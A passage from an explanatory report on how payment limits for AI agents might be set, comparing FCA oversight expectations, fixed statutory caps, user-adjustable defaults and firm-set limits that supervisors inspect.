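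Someone who asks a general-purpose chatbot where to invest may be relying on a company the FCA doesn't regulate. The Paypers reports that only 40% of consumers recognise that they have no recourse after acting on advice from such tools. According to Legal 500, Rathi said the boundary for AI and advice may eventually have to move, but called that a question for society and Parliament.

### What regulators ask for instead

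Regulators that don't fix an amount still expect firms to control their agents. The FCA expects firms to show that they understand "the degree of autonomy those systems have", their risks and the necessary controls, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Address AI Agent Risks or Face Action, FCA Warns Financial Firms*. The controls have to work in real time and under stress. The firm and its senior managers remain responsible even if another company supplies the agent. The FCA can fine a firm that breaks existing requirements, ban individuals from regulated work or prosecute.

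This approach avoids requiring a person to approve everything. The law firm Burges Salmon quotes the view that relying on a human in the loop for every agent action "is unlikely to be realistic". Addleshaw Goddard suggests that firms limit an agent's autonomy by the value or risk of the transaction and keep a clear audit trail. This is effectively an approval threshold, and each firm decides the amount.

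The FCA's good-practice guidance of October 2026 creates no new expectations, according to Mondaq's *UK FCA Guidance On AI In Financial Services* (2026), but a firm should be ready to explain its approach if asked. It should be able to name who oversees each AI model from day to day and who is ultimately accountable. National Law Review adds that firms should set a clear risk appetite, meaning how much risk they are willing to accept, and that the FCA found gaps in documentation where firms had no formal process for approving AI uses. None of these sources gives a checklist for payment agents, but a firm could assemble evidence like this:

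| What the FCA expects | What a payments firm could show |
|---|---|
| An understanding of the agent's autonomy | A list of each agent's functions and limits, including those of any sub-agents |
| A named person accountable | The senior manager responsible and the employee who oversees the agent each day |
| A clear risk appetite | The calculation behind each limit, and the largest loss the firm accepts |
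| Controls that work in real time and under stress | Results of test payments just above the limit and of 200 duplicates sent at once |
| Meaningful human oversight | The share of planted errors that reviewers catch |
| Reporting of serious failures and near misses | A log of payments the controls stopped, with the cause of each |

The near misses in the last row could become the most useful evidence. If an agent reads a €9,500 invoice as €95,000 and the limit stops the payment, the firm loses no money but learns that the agent can misplace a decimal point. The FCA wants firms to include significant near misses in their incident reporting. If enough firms do, the FCA could estimate how often agents make large errors, which no single firm can do well.

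Such a file can show that the firm had reasons for choosing $10,000, that the software enforces the limit and that somebody would notice if it stopped working, though it can't prove that $10,000 was the right amount. Knight Capital would have failed on enforcement, since its software didn't enforce its $2 million account limit.

Mondaq suggests that the FCA's expectations will also rise with an agent's autonomy, and that a firm whose AI has little autonomy and plenty of human involvement may reasonably treat some of the guidance as less relevant. A bank that raises its agent's limit from £1,000 to £50,000 should therefore expect to need better evidence for the higher limit.

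The importer has no financial supervisor, but its bank does, and the bank may start to ask business customers for similar evidence before it accepts payments from their agents. The importer already has most of that evidence, because the director needs the same records to set her limits.

### A fixed amount for consumers

A law could require a person to approve any payment above, say, £100 that an AI agent makes from a consumer's account. This would protect people who never open the settings menu. It would also simplify disputes if it made the bank refund any payment above the limit that nobody had approved. Without a refund rule, the consumer might not get the money back even though the payment broke the law.

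A family whose agent orders £120 of groceries every week would have to approve 52 nearly identical payments a year, and would soon do it without reading them. A fraudulent shop, however, could charge £99 several times without needing approval. The law would need a cumulative limit to stop the repeated charges, and probably an exemption for regular sellers. These additions would remove the simplicity that made a fixed amount attractive.

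The law would also apply only when the bank knew an agent was paying. Until banks can identify agents reliably, honest suppliers would follow the rule and others could avoid it.

A fixed amount makes more sense as a backstop against ruinous losses. It would have to be high enough that most households rarely reached it, and adjust automatically for inflation. Even then, a loss that ruins one household is minor for another.

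### A default that users may change

Under this design, an agent starts with a preset limit, such as £50 a payment and £200 a month, and the user can raise or lower it. The family with the grocery agent would raise the limit for one supermarket and no longer need to approve purchases there. Someone who never thought about limits would still have some protection.

The EU regulation gives customers the option to set a limit but doesn't require a starting amount, so a customer who ignores the option may have no limit at all. Research on retirement savings has repeatedly found that many people keep whatever contribution rate their employer preselects, so the starting amount would probably matter more than the right to change it. A regulator is better placed to choose that amount than an agent's supplier, which may earn more when the agent spends more.

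People also relax their settings with experience, as users of Anthropic's coding agent did. Some will have good reason to, because their agent has worked well for months, but others will raise the limit because the app keeps prompting them to. The EU text stops payment providers from changing the limit on their own, but its article on limits doesn't stop an AI company from urging users to change it. A regulator could forbid such prompts at the moment of purchase, when a user who wants the goods is least likely to think about the limit.

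The EU limit blocks a payment instead of asking the customer to approve it. If an agent tries to pay €600 under a €500 limit, the customer has to raise the limit and may have to wait four hours before paying. That delay is tolerable when buying a sofa but inconvenient when buying a ticket for a train that leaves in an hour. A better default would hold the payment and ask the customer to approve that one purchase, leaving the limit unchanged. This default would also suit consumers better than a fixed statutory amount, because each user could easily correct a badly chosen limit.

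### Firm-set limits that supervisors inspect

American stockbrokers already work under a rule like this. The SEC's market access rule, described earlier, requires automatic limits but lets each broker set the amounts. Similarly, since March 2026, Britain's FCA has let payment firms set their own contactless card limits instead of imposing a fixed £100 cap.

The design lets each firm use its knowledge of its own payments and revise a limit quickly. But a firm may choose a limit that suits itself. A bank that expects customers to bear most of the losses from an agent's mistakes has little reason to pay for careful reviews. Inspection can correct this only if supervisors look at customers' losses as well as the firm's own.

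Supervisors may also struggle to keep up. The FCA is building AI tools to help, including one that will monitor around 9,000 small firms that report market transactions, according to National Law Review's *Agentic AI* (2026). Similar software could look for payments bunched just under a firm's limit or for reviewers who approve within seconds, but it couldn't easily show whether the limit itself was sensible. The Mills Review warns that the FCA must calibrate closer monitoring to avoid inadvertently discouraging reasonable risk-taking. A supervisor that questioned every limit above the industry average would push firms towards the same limit and lose the main advantage of letting them choose.

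This is the best of the three designs for banks, payment companies and licensed agent suppliers, provided they bear a fair share of the losses. It can't cover unsupervised companies such as the importer.

The importer can copy part of it. The purchasing manager wants orders to go through quickly, so he or she shouldn't fix the limit alone. The finance director can propose each amount and show the calculation behind it, and the board can approve it and see a yearly report of errors, near misses and missed test invoices. An outside accountant could test whether the payment software actually stops a payment of $10,001. For wages and other payments where a mistake would mainly hurt someone else, the board should ask for a lower limit than the formula gives, because the people who would bear that loss have no say in setting it.
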